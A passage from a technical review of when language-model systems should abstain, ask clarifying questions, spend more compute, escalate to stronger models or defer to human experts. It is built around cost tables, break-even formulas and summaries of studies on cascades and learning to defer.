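| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reward training made the model abstain far more often. It remains unclear whether any variant was better than another, or than a calibrated self-check that needs no reinforcement learning. The selector's gain over the self-check on TriviaQA was statistically clear. But on NQ-Open, where Terven and colleagues used thresholds calibrated on TriviaQA, every method did worse than abstaining on every question would have. The true risks are probably lower than reported, because the automatic grading rejected some correct answers.

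This experiment also suggests that GRPO's division by the standard deviation is not the only reason coverage is hard to adjust. Terven and colleagues left out that step, but raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% still lowered coverage on TriviaQA by only about 2 percentage points in the two variants they report. One possible reason is that if every response in a group is an answer, a higher penalty lowers all the rewards equally and cancels out.

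The training runs were small, taking about two hours on one machine for each reward-trained model and 38 minutes for each selector. Larger runs might do better, so the study is weak evidence against abstention training, though it is better evidence that the gains don't come easily.

### Spreading the cost of training over questions

Training pays for itself if enough questions follow. Suppose it costs $100,000 and replaces four extra samples at $0.002 each. It then saves $0.008 per question and breaks even after 12.5 million questions. These figures are illustrative, like the others in this table:

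| One-off cost | Samples replaced | Saving per question | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 for training | Four at $0.002 | $0.008 | 12.5 million questions |
| $100,000 for training | Four at $0.014 | $0.056 | 1.8 million questions |
| $10,000 for a probe | Four at $0.002 | $0.008 | 1.25 million questions |
| $10,000 for a probe | Four at $0.014 | $0.056 | 180,000 questions |

The probe's cost is based on people marking 2,000 answers at $5 each. If a program can mark them, the main expense is running the model on the questions, which costs $28 at 1.4 cents each. The probe would then break even after 3,500 questions at the smaller saving.

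A company that handles 1,000 questions a day would take 34 years to reach 12.5 million. A service that replaces its model every six months would need about 68,000 questions a day to recover the $100,000 before training again. Large providers handle far more than that, and many of them train for accuracy anyway, so TAPS adds only the expense of the probe.

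## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

Probes and abstention training help a system judge what the model knows, but sometimes only the user has the missing information. If someone asks "When did the bridge open?" without saying which bridge, even a model that knew every opening date could give the wrong one. More samples would only show how often the model guesses each bridge, and longer reasoning can't reveal which one the user meant. The system could abstain, but asking a short question may let it give the right answer.

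### Ambiguity and ignorance

In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) call a request ambiguous if it has several readings with different answers, and underspecified if it has one reading but lacks a fact that the answer depends on. The bridge question is ambiguous, while "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many are left?" is underspecified. In both cases the user can supply what is missing.

*Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that researchers have used the spread of sampled outputs as a sign of ambiguity. But ignorance can also cause spread. Suppose a model is asked ten times when "the bridge" opened, and it answers 1932 (Sydney Harbour) five times and 1883 (Brooklyn) five times. A weaker model, asked about the Sydney Harbour Bridge by name, answers 1932 five times and 1923 five times. The semantic entropy is 0.69 in both cases. A developer can tell the cases apart by adding the missing detail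 and sampling again. Naming the bridge makes the first model's answers agree, but the weaker model's answers were split even with the name in the question. An ambiguous question can also produce no spread, if the model assumes Sydney every time.

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) try to measure ambiguity separately with a method called Intent-Sim. The model writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and samples ten replies. The ambiguity score is the semantic entropy of these replies, rather than of the model's answers.

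For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations. That gives an entropy of 0.50, but few real users would mean nominations. The method measures ambiguity among users simulated by the model, who may not match real users.

Zhang and Choi tested how well Intent-Sim chooses which requests to clarify when the system may ask about only 10% of them. GPT-3.5 was given every interpretation of each request and wrote both the clarifying questions and the replies, so the test covered only the choice of requests. Choosing at random would achieve 10% of the improvement from clarifying every request. Across six combinations of model and task, Intent-Sim achieved 6% to 24%, with an average of 14%. Ordinary semantic entropy achieved 13%, so separating ambiguity from the model's lack of knowledge hardly helped. The models tested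 were GPT-3 and Llama 2, and newer ones may simulate users better.

In the same study, clarifying every ambiguous factual question raised GPT-3's accuracy from 23% to 41% when all readings counted equally. When each reading counted roughly in proportion to how often real users meant it, accuracy rose only from 52% to 62%, because the obvious reading was usually right.

### What a reply is worth

A question is worth asking if the expected loss it avoids is greater than the cost of the extra turn. Decision theorists call the avoided loss the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as:

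VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(after reply y) − V(now)

Here V is the expected payoff of the best available action, and p(y) is the probability of reply y to question q. The system asks q when VoI(q) exceeds the cost c.

Suppose the user means Sydney with 80% probability and Brooklyn with 20%, and a wrong guess loses L. Guessing Sydney loses 0.2L on average. If a reply would settle the matter, the value of asking is 0.2L. The cost has several parts:

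- Tokens. A 15-token question and a 5-token reply add about 0.1 cents at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, including the text that the model re-reads in the next turn. If the conversation contains a 100,000-token document, re-reading it costs up to 80 cents, though less at a cached rate.
- The user's time. Fifteen seconds cost 25 cents at $60 an hour.
- Delay. A job that stops to ask a question in the evening may not resume until morning.
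- Patience. If 5% of users leave instead of replying, and an answer is worth $2 to them, the question costs another 10 cents on average.

The table compares three options, counting only tokens and the user's time. A wrong guess adds a second run and the time the user takes to notice the mistake, which is 30 seconds for the date, one minute for the report and ten minutes for the agent's job. If the system answers both readings, the user needs five seconds to pick the right one.

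| Task | One run | Guess the likelier reading | Answer both | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date | $0.014 | $0.12 | $0.11 | $0.27 |
| Report with a 20,000-token trace | $0.80 | $1.16 | $1.68 | $1.05 |
| Agent's job | $20 | $26.00 | $40.08 | $20.25 |

When a question about a short fact has two possible readings, answering both is slightly better than guessing one and much better than asking which the user meant. If the user might not notice a wrong date and print it in a brochure, guessing becomes far worse, but answering both is still the best option. Answering every reading stops working when there are many of them, as with a request to "book a flight to London", which could have hundreds.

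For the $20 job, asking is worthwhile even if the agent is 99% sure it has read the request correctly, since a 1% chance of losing $30 is an expected loss of 30 cents. But if the interruption takes ten minutes of the user's time instead of 15 seconds, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a wrong guess is above a third. The value of the user's lost time therefore matters far more than the price of the tokens.

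A clarifying question is worth less when the model is less likely to answer correctly even after the user replies. If the model is right 95% of the time once it knows what the user meant, a reply raises its chance of being right from 76% to 95%. If it is right only 30% of the time, the reply raises its chance from 24% to 30%. With $2 at stake, the reply is worth 38 cents in the first case and 12 cents in the second, so a question that costs 25 cents is worth asking only in the first.

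### A rule that prices each question

Dong and colleagues turned the formula into a procedure. The model lists possible questions, predicts the user's replies, and estimates how each reply would change its beliefs. It then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost, or acts if no question is worth the cost. The researchers tested this on guessing games in which the model had to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or a medical condition, worth 10. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

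| Cost per question | Score with the rule | Score of the best alternative | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always ask five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Ask until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never ask |

The rule did well when the penalty for asking was small, even though the researchers tuned only the alternatives to each penalty. At the two highest penalties, it asked too many questions. If the model's estimates were accurate, the rule should on average do at least as well as never asking, so the negative score suggests that the model overestimated how informative the answers would be.

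The score also leaves out the compute needed to choose a question. With five candidate questions, 15 possible conditions and yes-or-no replies, choosing one might take 85 short model calls per turn. At a sixth of a cent each, those calls would cost 14 cents, more than half the cost of the user's time in the example above.

### Finding the missing fact

A question helps only if it asks for the right fact. Most of the problems in *QuestBench* lack exactly one fact, and the model has to pick a question that would make the problem solvable from a list. Some of the planning problems need no question at all. The table shows accuracy without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step:

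| System | Logic puzzles | Planning | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 87% |
| Simple search program | 99.8% | 94% | 100% |

The mathematics problems offer only three or four questions to choose from on average, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. Even on logic puzzles that GPT-4o could solve once it had the missing fact, it chose a correct question only 27% of the time.

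The search program's success shows that computation can identify which fact is missing, even though it can't supply that fact. Longer reasoning might therefore produce better questions, but the evidence is mixed. When told to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 8% to 34% on planning, while GPT-4o fell from 24% to 16%.

The models also rarely recognised that they needed to ask. In a separate test, Li and colleagues let them answer "not sure" to planning problems, 42% of which lacked a necessary fact. Three of the leading models gave that answer in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

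### Agents with incomplete instructions

An agent that edits files and runs programs can spend hours working from a wrong assumption. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues studied this in *Ambig-SWE* (2025), using 500 real software bugs. GPT-4o shortened each bug report, removing much of the technical detail. The agents worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user whom the prompt required them to question.

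Asking significantly increased the number of bugs every model fixed, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B fixed 54% as many. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which probably made asking look somewhat more useful than it would be with a real user.

Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps with questions and 65 without, so asking reduces the steps per fixed bug only if it raises the number of fixes by more than 15%. But steps are a rough measure of cost. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 without questions on only 100 of the bugs, because its extra exploration made that condition much more expensive.

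In another test, the agents received either a full or a short report and chose whether to ask a clarifying question. When the prompt strongly encouraged questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 18% of the short reports and asked needlessly about 3% of the full ones. Llama asked about nearly every report, including 93% of the full ones, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

### How many questions?

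In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that agents could otherwise complete. Of 100 tasks that required software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47 at least once in three attempts when it couldn't ask clarifying questions, and 78 when it could. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more tasks when they could ask, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question.

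The researchers also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how available the user was. The table gives the total number of questions in 300 runs and the gain in the average score for partial progress:

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other work, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
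| Waiting to answer, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |

Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, or about 20 more completed tasks over 300 runs. At 25 cents a question, that is roughly 78 cents per additional task. The next 80 questions added only 2.3 points, which could be chance, at about $2.90 per additional task. Both costs are low if the task matters, but they would be 40 times as high if each interruption took ten minutes.

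Asking less often isn't always more efficient. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its successes rose from 69 to 91, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and its successes stayed at 79.

### Asking before the work is done

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of a reply falls over time. They gave agents the missing information at fixed points in a run, whether or not the agents would have asked for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

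| When the information arrived | Goal, tool tasks | Data source, tool tasks | Goal, software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On the tool tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value by the halfway point. After that, it did harm in a few cases, such as when a data source was named very late, but late information about software repairs still helped a lot. The results therefore don't support the abstract's claim that information after the midpoint is worse than none as a general rule.

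Late replies also waste work. On office tasks, when the information arrived 90% of the way through, up to 22% of the agent's earlier actions had been unnecessary. For a $20 job with evenly priced steps, that is about $3.90, enough for 15 questions at 25 cents each. In 300 sessions where agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked 52% of the time, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 23% of the time, with its first question coming halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

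For new software projects, *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared asking all questions before coding with continuing to ask while coding. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when all the questions came first, and 7 succeeded only when the questions continued. With the other model, the counts were 29 and 3. An agent repairing existing software should probably read the code before it asks. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 did this and needed about four questions per bug, while Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away and needed six for about the same amount of information.

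### Training with a question budget

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to keep within an average number of questions per task. The training subtracts a price λ for each question and adjusts that price after every batch:

λ ← λ + 0.1 × (average questions − budget)

If the model asks 0.9 questions per task on a budget of 0.5, λ rises by 0.04. If it asks too few, λ falls, but never below zero. The developer chooses the budget, and the training finds the price that enforces it. The table shows both runs at each budget where available:

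| Budget | Questions per task | Program tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | about 75% and 76% |
| 1.0 | about 0.86 | 76.4% and 77.8% |

With a budget of 0.5, the model asked about half as many questions without a significant change in accuracy. Budgets above 1 brought no further gain, and budgets of 0 and 0.25 lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model. Some of the improvement came from better programming, since the model trained at 0.75 also outperformed the untrained model on tasks where both asked exactly one question. Every task in the experiment had a faulty description, so the results don't show whether the trained model would avoid needless questions about complete ones.

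### Users who answer badly, or trust too much

Almost all of these experiments used simulated users, which are unusually cooperative. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user answers from a written statement of the intended meaning. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), it responds to a vague request for "more details" by asking the assistant to be specific. Real users may misunderstand the question, not know the answer, or give up. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Deepseek-v2 often asked about programming details that users were unlikely to know. If only half of the replies are useful, asking is worth half as much. In the 80/20 example, a 25-cent question is then worth asking only when a wrong guess loses more than $2.50, instead of $1.25.

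Questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Everyone received one correct response and two that each broke a stated requirement. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more responses unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake about something a question had covered. The questions may not be the only cause, because these participants also received responses that matched their stated preferences.

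This effect could make a needless question harmful. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time once it knows which reading the user meant, and users catch half of its mistakes if it guesses but none if it asks first. When the likelier reading is correct 80% of the time, guessing leaves 14 unnoticed errors per hundred requests and asking leaves 10. When the likelier reading is correct 95% of the time, guessing leaves about 7 and asking still leaves 10.

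## When is more compute, a stronger model or a person worth the price?

A clarifying question helps only if the user has the missing information. When the model is the weak point, the system can use more compute on the question or pass it to a stronger model or a person. These options cost from a cent to several dollars, and they differ in how many errors they prevent and how long the user waits. Comparing them requires a price for errors and delay as well as for tokens.

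### The loss per question

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose three such prices. The price of error is the amount the user would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The price of delay is the amount they would pay to save a second of waiting, and the price of abstention is the amount they would pay to avoid getting no answer. The user here is the organisation that runs the system. The loss on a question is the sum of:

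- the compute cost
- the price of delay × the number of seconds
- the price of error, if the answer is wrong
- the price of abstention, if there is no answer

The best system has the lowest average loss, counting the price of the model, the delay and the errors. Suppose model A costs 1 cent and is wrong 10% of the time, while model B costs 20 cents, takes 30 seconds longer and is wrong 6% of the time. Delay costs $1 a minute. If an error costs $10, the average loss is $1.01 for A and $1.30 for B. If an error costs $100, the average loss is $10.01 for A and $6.70 for B.

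For abstention, this gives a version of Chow's rule, under which a model abstains when its chance of error exceeds the price of abstaining divided by the price of an error.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the expected cost of one right answer, and counts hiring a human expert as an option. That cost is 2 cents for a 1-cent model that is right half the time and $1.02 for a $1 model that is right 98% of the time. The cheap model looks about 50 times better, but this assumes that someone can recognise wrong answers for free and that retrying eventually gives a right one. Zellinger and Thomson dispute the second assumption, because a model can keep failing on the same question. If each wrong answer costs $10, the average loss per answer, including the model's price, is $5.01 with the cheap model and $1.20 with the expensive one.

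### Two break-even rules

Extra compute pays when the price of error, multiplied by the fall in the error rate, is greater than the cost of the compute. Suppose additional sampling costs 9 cents per question and lowers the error rate by two percentage points. Over 100 questions, it costs $9 and prevents two errors, so it pays if an error costs more than $4.50. The table gives the break-even price of error for other cases:

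| Extra cost per question | 0.5 points fewer errors | 2 points fewer | 10 points fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.014 (one more short sample) | $2.80 | $0.70 | $0.14 |
| $0.09 | $18 | $4.50 | $0.90 |
| $0.80 (a 20,000-token trace) | $160 | $40 | $8 |
| $5 (a person's review) | $1,000 | $250 | $50 |

Delay and abstention add to the cost. If the 9-cent sampling also makes the user wait ten more seconds, and the user's time costs $1 a minute, the break-even price rises from $4.50 to about $12.80. If there is no delay but the system prevents the two errors by withholding three more answers per hundred, and each abstention costs $1, the break-even price rises from $4.50 to $6.

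The second rule decides which individual questions to send to a person. Let p be the model's chance of error on a question, h the person's chance of error, and c the cost of a review. The review pays when

p > h + c / (price of error)

If a review costs $5, the reviewer errs 2% of the time and each error costs $100, human review is worth the price when the model's chance of error is above 7% (2% + $5/$100).

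| Price of error | Send to the person if the model's chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $5 | Never |
| $10 | 52% |
| $100 | 7% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 2.05% |

However expensive errors become, the threshold stays above 2%, because handing a question to a person who errs more often than the model adds errors. The rule also needs a calibrated confidence score, since an overconfident model would answer questions it should hand over.

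The same rule applies to a stronger model. If a call costs 20 cents, an error costs $100, and the stronger model errs on 5% of such questions, the call is worth its price when the first model's chance of error is above 5.2%. The stronger model is also a better choice than the person here, because its average loss is $5.20 and the person's is $7. If it erred on 10% of these questions, the person would be the better choice.

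### Putting a price on an error

Most organisations don't know their price of error. Zellinger and Thomson show how to estimate one for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims, by multiplying the average payout by the chance that an error leads to a claim. They assume a payout of $500,000, one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two thirds of claims, and an error in one diagnosis in 100. On those assumptions, 100,000 diagnoses contain 1,000 errors, which lead to an average of two thirds of a claim. That is one claim per 1,500 errors, or a price of about $333 per error.

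They introduce this estimate as "about $1,000", and nothing in the calculation explains the difference from $333. The difference has little effect on the decision to use a $5 review, since the threshold is 3.5% at $333 and 2.5% at $1,000. The assumptions behind the estimate matter more. The formula treats every claim as ending in the average payout. If only one claim in four did, an error would cost $83 and the threshold would be 8%. The formula also leaves out harm to patients that never leads to a claim, and including it could make the true cost of an error many times higher.

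Because such estimates are rough, Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best system at each price in a range. Often the same system is best over most of the range.

### When reasoning pays

Zellinger and Thomson applied their framework to 500 of the hardest MATH competition problems, comparing three reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) with three non-reasoning models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B). The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

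If delay costs nothing, the reasoning models are the better choice even when an error costs very little. Zellinger and Thomson put the break-even price of an error at $0.01 in their abstract and $0.20 in their results section. *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (Zellinger, 2026), a doctoral thesis that incorporates the study, repeats both figures. The first break-even rule suggests that $0.20 is closer for a typical reasoning model. Even if reasoning prevented 30 errors per hundred questions, a break-even price of $0.01 would allow only 0.3 cents of extra compute per question, and Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of a query at 1 to 10 cents. Even $0.20 is very little, since a wrong answer that makes a worker spend five minutes redoing the task costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

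Delay changes the result much more. At $10 a minute (a wage of $600 an hour), the introduction gives a break-even price of $10 and the results section gives $100. Both are plausible, since a model that takes a minute longer and prevents ten errors per hundred questions breaks even at $100, while one that takes 20 seconds longer and prevents 30 breaks even at about $11.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than inference. This is convincing for hard questions, where the stronger model prevents many errors. On easy questions, both models may be right nearly every time, so the extra compute prevents few errors. If an 80-cent trace prevents two errors per hundred questions, it is worth the price only when an error costs more than $40. Their dollar figures also reflect models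 and prices from June 2025.

### Cascades

A cascade tries to avoid paying for the strong model on easy questions. It sends every question to a cheap model first, and passes on only those the cheap model is unsure of. Suppose a 1-cent model gets 80 of 100 questions right, a 10-cent model gets 92 right, and the cascade passes on the 30 questions with the lowest confidence scores:

| | Questions | Cheap model wrong | Strong model wrong |
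|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model answers | 70 | 5 | 2 |
| Passed on | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 8 |

The cascade makes 5 + 6 = 11 errors and costs $4, while the strong model alone makes 8 errors and costs $10. The cascade saves $6 but adds three errors, so the strong model alone is better if an error costs more than $2. A cascade that sent 30 randomly chosen questions to the strong model would make about 16 errors.

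In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, each cascade tried one of the three non-reasoning models first and used a self-check as the confidence score to decide whether to pass the question to the strong model, Qwen3 235B. When delay was free, Qwen3 alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. Cascades did better when delay was expensive, because many questions never reached the slow reasoning model. The break-even error cost rose to $10 when delay cost 50 cents a minute, and to $1,000 when delay cost $10 a minute.

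The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. It beat Qwen3 used alone in most scenarios, even at $10,000 per error, although Llama 3.1 405B did worse by itself than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to its self-checks, which detected errors better than those of the other two models. But the test had only 250 questions, so at $10,000 per error, a single mistake changes the average loss by $40. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which may have made its self-checks look better than they were, though Zellinger and Thomson think this effect is small.

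*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) reached a more favourable result by comparing cascades with single models at the same budget. Across five question sets and nine confidence scores, with eight models to choose from, two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the budget. The two studies are compatible. A cascade makes good use of a budget too small to run the best model on every question, but such a budget rarely makes sense if errors are expensive.

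Longer cascades added almost nothing. Allowing three, four or five models failed to improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Bouchard explains this with a formula for the accuracy a two-model cascade gains by using a confidence score instead of passing on questions at random, averaged over all possible shares passed on:

gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

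Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first and second models. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's score separates its own right and wrong answers, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score separates the second model's right and wrong answers. With accuracies of 80% and 92% and AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.7, the gain is 3.3 points. If the score did not predict the second model's errors at all, the gain would be 4.8 points.

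If a score mainly reflects question difficulty, it predicts both models' errors, so the cascade sends the stronger model many questions that it also gets wrong. Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.9. When the scores reflected only the current model's errors, adding a third model raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five question sets. When the scores largely reflected shared difficulty, the gain disappeared.

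Most cascades wait for the first model's complete answer. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the system can hand over partway through, after weighing compute use against the harm from errors. This could avoid generating the rest of a long trace.

### Early abstention

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, which makes long cascades less useful but lets a cheap model predict when a strong one would abstain. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) sets two confidence thresholds for every model except the last. The model answers if its confidence is above the higher threshold and passes the question on if it is between the two. If its confidence is below the lower threshold, the whole system abstains without running a stronger model.

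Letting earlier models in a cascade abstain, rather than only the last one, lowered cost by an average of 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0% across six question sets, while the abstention rate rose by 4.1%. The overall loss, which combines all three over a range of prices, fell by 2.2%.

In their worked example, the strong model would abstain on 30% of questions. The cheap model abstains first on a fifth of these, or 6% of all questions, and on another 1.5% that the strong model would have answered. The system therefore skips the strong model on 7.5% of questions and saves about nine tenths of the cost each time. Total cost falls by about 6.75%, while abstentions rise from 30% to 31.5%.

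If the full cascade costs 10 cents per question, early abstention saves about 68 cents per hundred questions but adds 1.5 abstentions. Ignoring any errors these prevent, it saves money overall only if an abstention costs less than 45 cents. It would lose money if every abstention led to a $5 review. Consistent with this, the experiments showed gains mainly where compute was expensive and abstention was cheap.

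The effect of early abstention varied widely between pairs of models. It cut the loss by 24% when a Llama model with 1 billion parameters screened texts for a Llama model with 405 billion to summarise. It raised the loss by 12% on school mathematics with two Qwen models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

### Cascades that end with a person

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) adds a human expert as the last stage of a cascade of language models. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answers first, and one with 8 billion takes over if the first has low confidence. The expert gets the questions on which the system's confidence estimate is too uncertain, and the system adjusts its thresholds as the expert's answers come in. On two sets of school science questions and one set of medical exam questions, the cascade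 had a lower total loss over 1,000 questions than either model used singly with the same option of asking the expert. The result on a second medical set was unclear.

The study used the correct answer in place of a real expert's reply, so the simulated expert never erred, and the penalty for a referral was a tenth of the penalty for an error. By the second break-even rule, the system should refer any question with more than a 10% chance of error. Instead, it refers questions when its estimate of that chance is imprecise. If the estimate is precise, the system may give an answer that has only a 50% chance of being right. A threshold on the chance of error itself would probably work better.

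In Zellinger and Thomson's *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), a fast model answers a question, passes it to a reasoning model, or sends it straight to a human expert, depending on its confidence. This saves less time than one might expect, because the reasoning model gets a harder mix of questions and takes longer on each.

The length of the reasoning trace can also serve as a confidence score without extra compute. Zellinger reports that abstaining on questions with long traces gave accuracy of over 99% for Qwen3 and 97% for DeepSeek R1, but did not help o3. However, by the time the system abstains, it has already used the compute for its longest traces.

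### Comparing the model with the person on each case

People also find some cases harder than others, so the system needs an estimate of the person's accuracy on each case as well as the model's confidence. Research on learning to defer considers both. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) name Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as the field's foundations in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. Both trained a model together with a rule for handing cases to an expert. If reviews were free, the best rule would give each case to the model or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. If reviews aren't free, the rule should send a case to the expert only when the expert's added probability of being right, multiplied by the price of an error, exceeds the cost of the review.

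Suppose a clinic has 100 scans of three kinds, an error costs $100 and a review costs $5:

| Kind of scan | Number | Model's error rate | Person's error rate | Gain from a review, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 2% | 4% | −$2 |
| Rare condition | 10 | 30% | 5% | $25 |
| Blurred | 10 | 40% | 38% | $2 |

The model is least reliable on the blurred scans, so a confidence threshold would send those first. But the person can hardly read them either, and a $5 review gains only $2. The best rule sends only the rare conditions:

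| Who decides | Reviews | Errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 0 | 8.6 | $860 |
| Person only | 100 | 7.5 | $1,250 |
| Model, with its least confident 20 scans sent to the person | 20 | 5.9 | $690 |
| Model, with only the rare conditions sent to the person | 10 | 6.1 | $660 |

Learning such a rule requires a record of the person's answers on many cases, including some that the model handles well. With several experts, the standard method needs an answer from every expert on every training example. For 10,000 examples and three experts at $5 an answer, that would cost $150,000. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert about each example, and choose the examples on which the candidate rules disagree most. They matched the standard method's accuracy with less than 40% of the queries. Part of their theory assumes that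 at least one expert is right on every case, which would often be false for the blurred scans.

### Evidence from breast screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to medical imaging with a system called CoDoC. It learns from past cases which AI scores have been more reliable than clinicians' opinions, uses the AI's reading for those and defers to clinicians on the rest. In the UK breast screening programme they studied, two people read each scan and a third settles disagreements. Compared with this procedure, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms, missed no more cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers calculated these results from past cases, so they don't show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the scans CoDoC sent them.

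In MASAI, a randomised trial of about 80,000 women in Sweden, an AI score determined whether one radiologist or two read each scan. In the first results (Lång et al., 2023), screening with AI detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard double reading. The false alarm rate was the same, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the better detection may not come from the allocation of readers. The trial supports using a score to allocate expert time, but it doesn't test leaving cases to the AI alone, since a person still read every scan.

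### When experts are busy

Expert time can cost more than all the computation. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a day and sends 15% of them to people for five minutes each. The reviews take 125 hours and cost $7,500, while answering every question once at 1.4 cents each costs $140. This is another reason to spend compute on a better confidence score, since each percentage point cut from the deferral rate at the same risk saves 5 cents per question, averaged over all questions, which would pay for three more samples per question.

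If the questions arrive faster than people can review them, a queue forms. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of waiting to the second break-even rule. In their experiments, one question arrives in each round, and the experts have a 35% chance of completing a review before the next round. If an error costs $100, their other settings correspond to $25 for a review and $3 for each round that a question waits. A question that joins a queue of b others waits (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds on average. Counting only that question's own wait, the thresholds are:

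| Questions already waiting | Expected cost of waiting | Defer if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.57 | 31% |
| 4 | $39.86 | 65% |
| 7 | $65.57 | 91% |

As the queue grows, the system should therefore answer more questions itself and accept more errors. The full method also counts the delay that each referral causes for later questions, which raises the thresholds further.

The system also has to estimate how accurate its answers are at each confidence level, but it gets data on this only when an expert reviews an answer. If the estimate for some level is too high, the system stops sending those questions to experts and gets no more data to correct it. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate until enough answers have been reviewed.

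Saketos and colleagues tested their method in simulations with small Qwen models, using agreement among 20 samples as the confidence score. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide to correctness. Even when all 20 samples from a 4-billion-parameter model agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time. A system that treated the agreement rate as the true chance of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, that system did about as well as the standard version of Saketos and colleagues' method, but a less cautious version of their method had the lowest avoidable loss. The simulated experts were always right, so these results don't account for mistakes by tired or hurried reviewers.

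### Reviewers who trust the model too much

A reviewer who sees the model's answer may accept it without checking it. In the experiment described earlier, Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem among ordinary users, who checked recommendations less carefully after answering clarifying questions.

Suppose a reviewer accepts the model's answer without checking in a share s of cases, and otherwise errs 2% of the time. The review then prevents only 1 − s as many errors for the same price, so the threshold becomes

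p > h + c / ((1 − s) × price of error)

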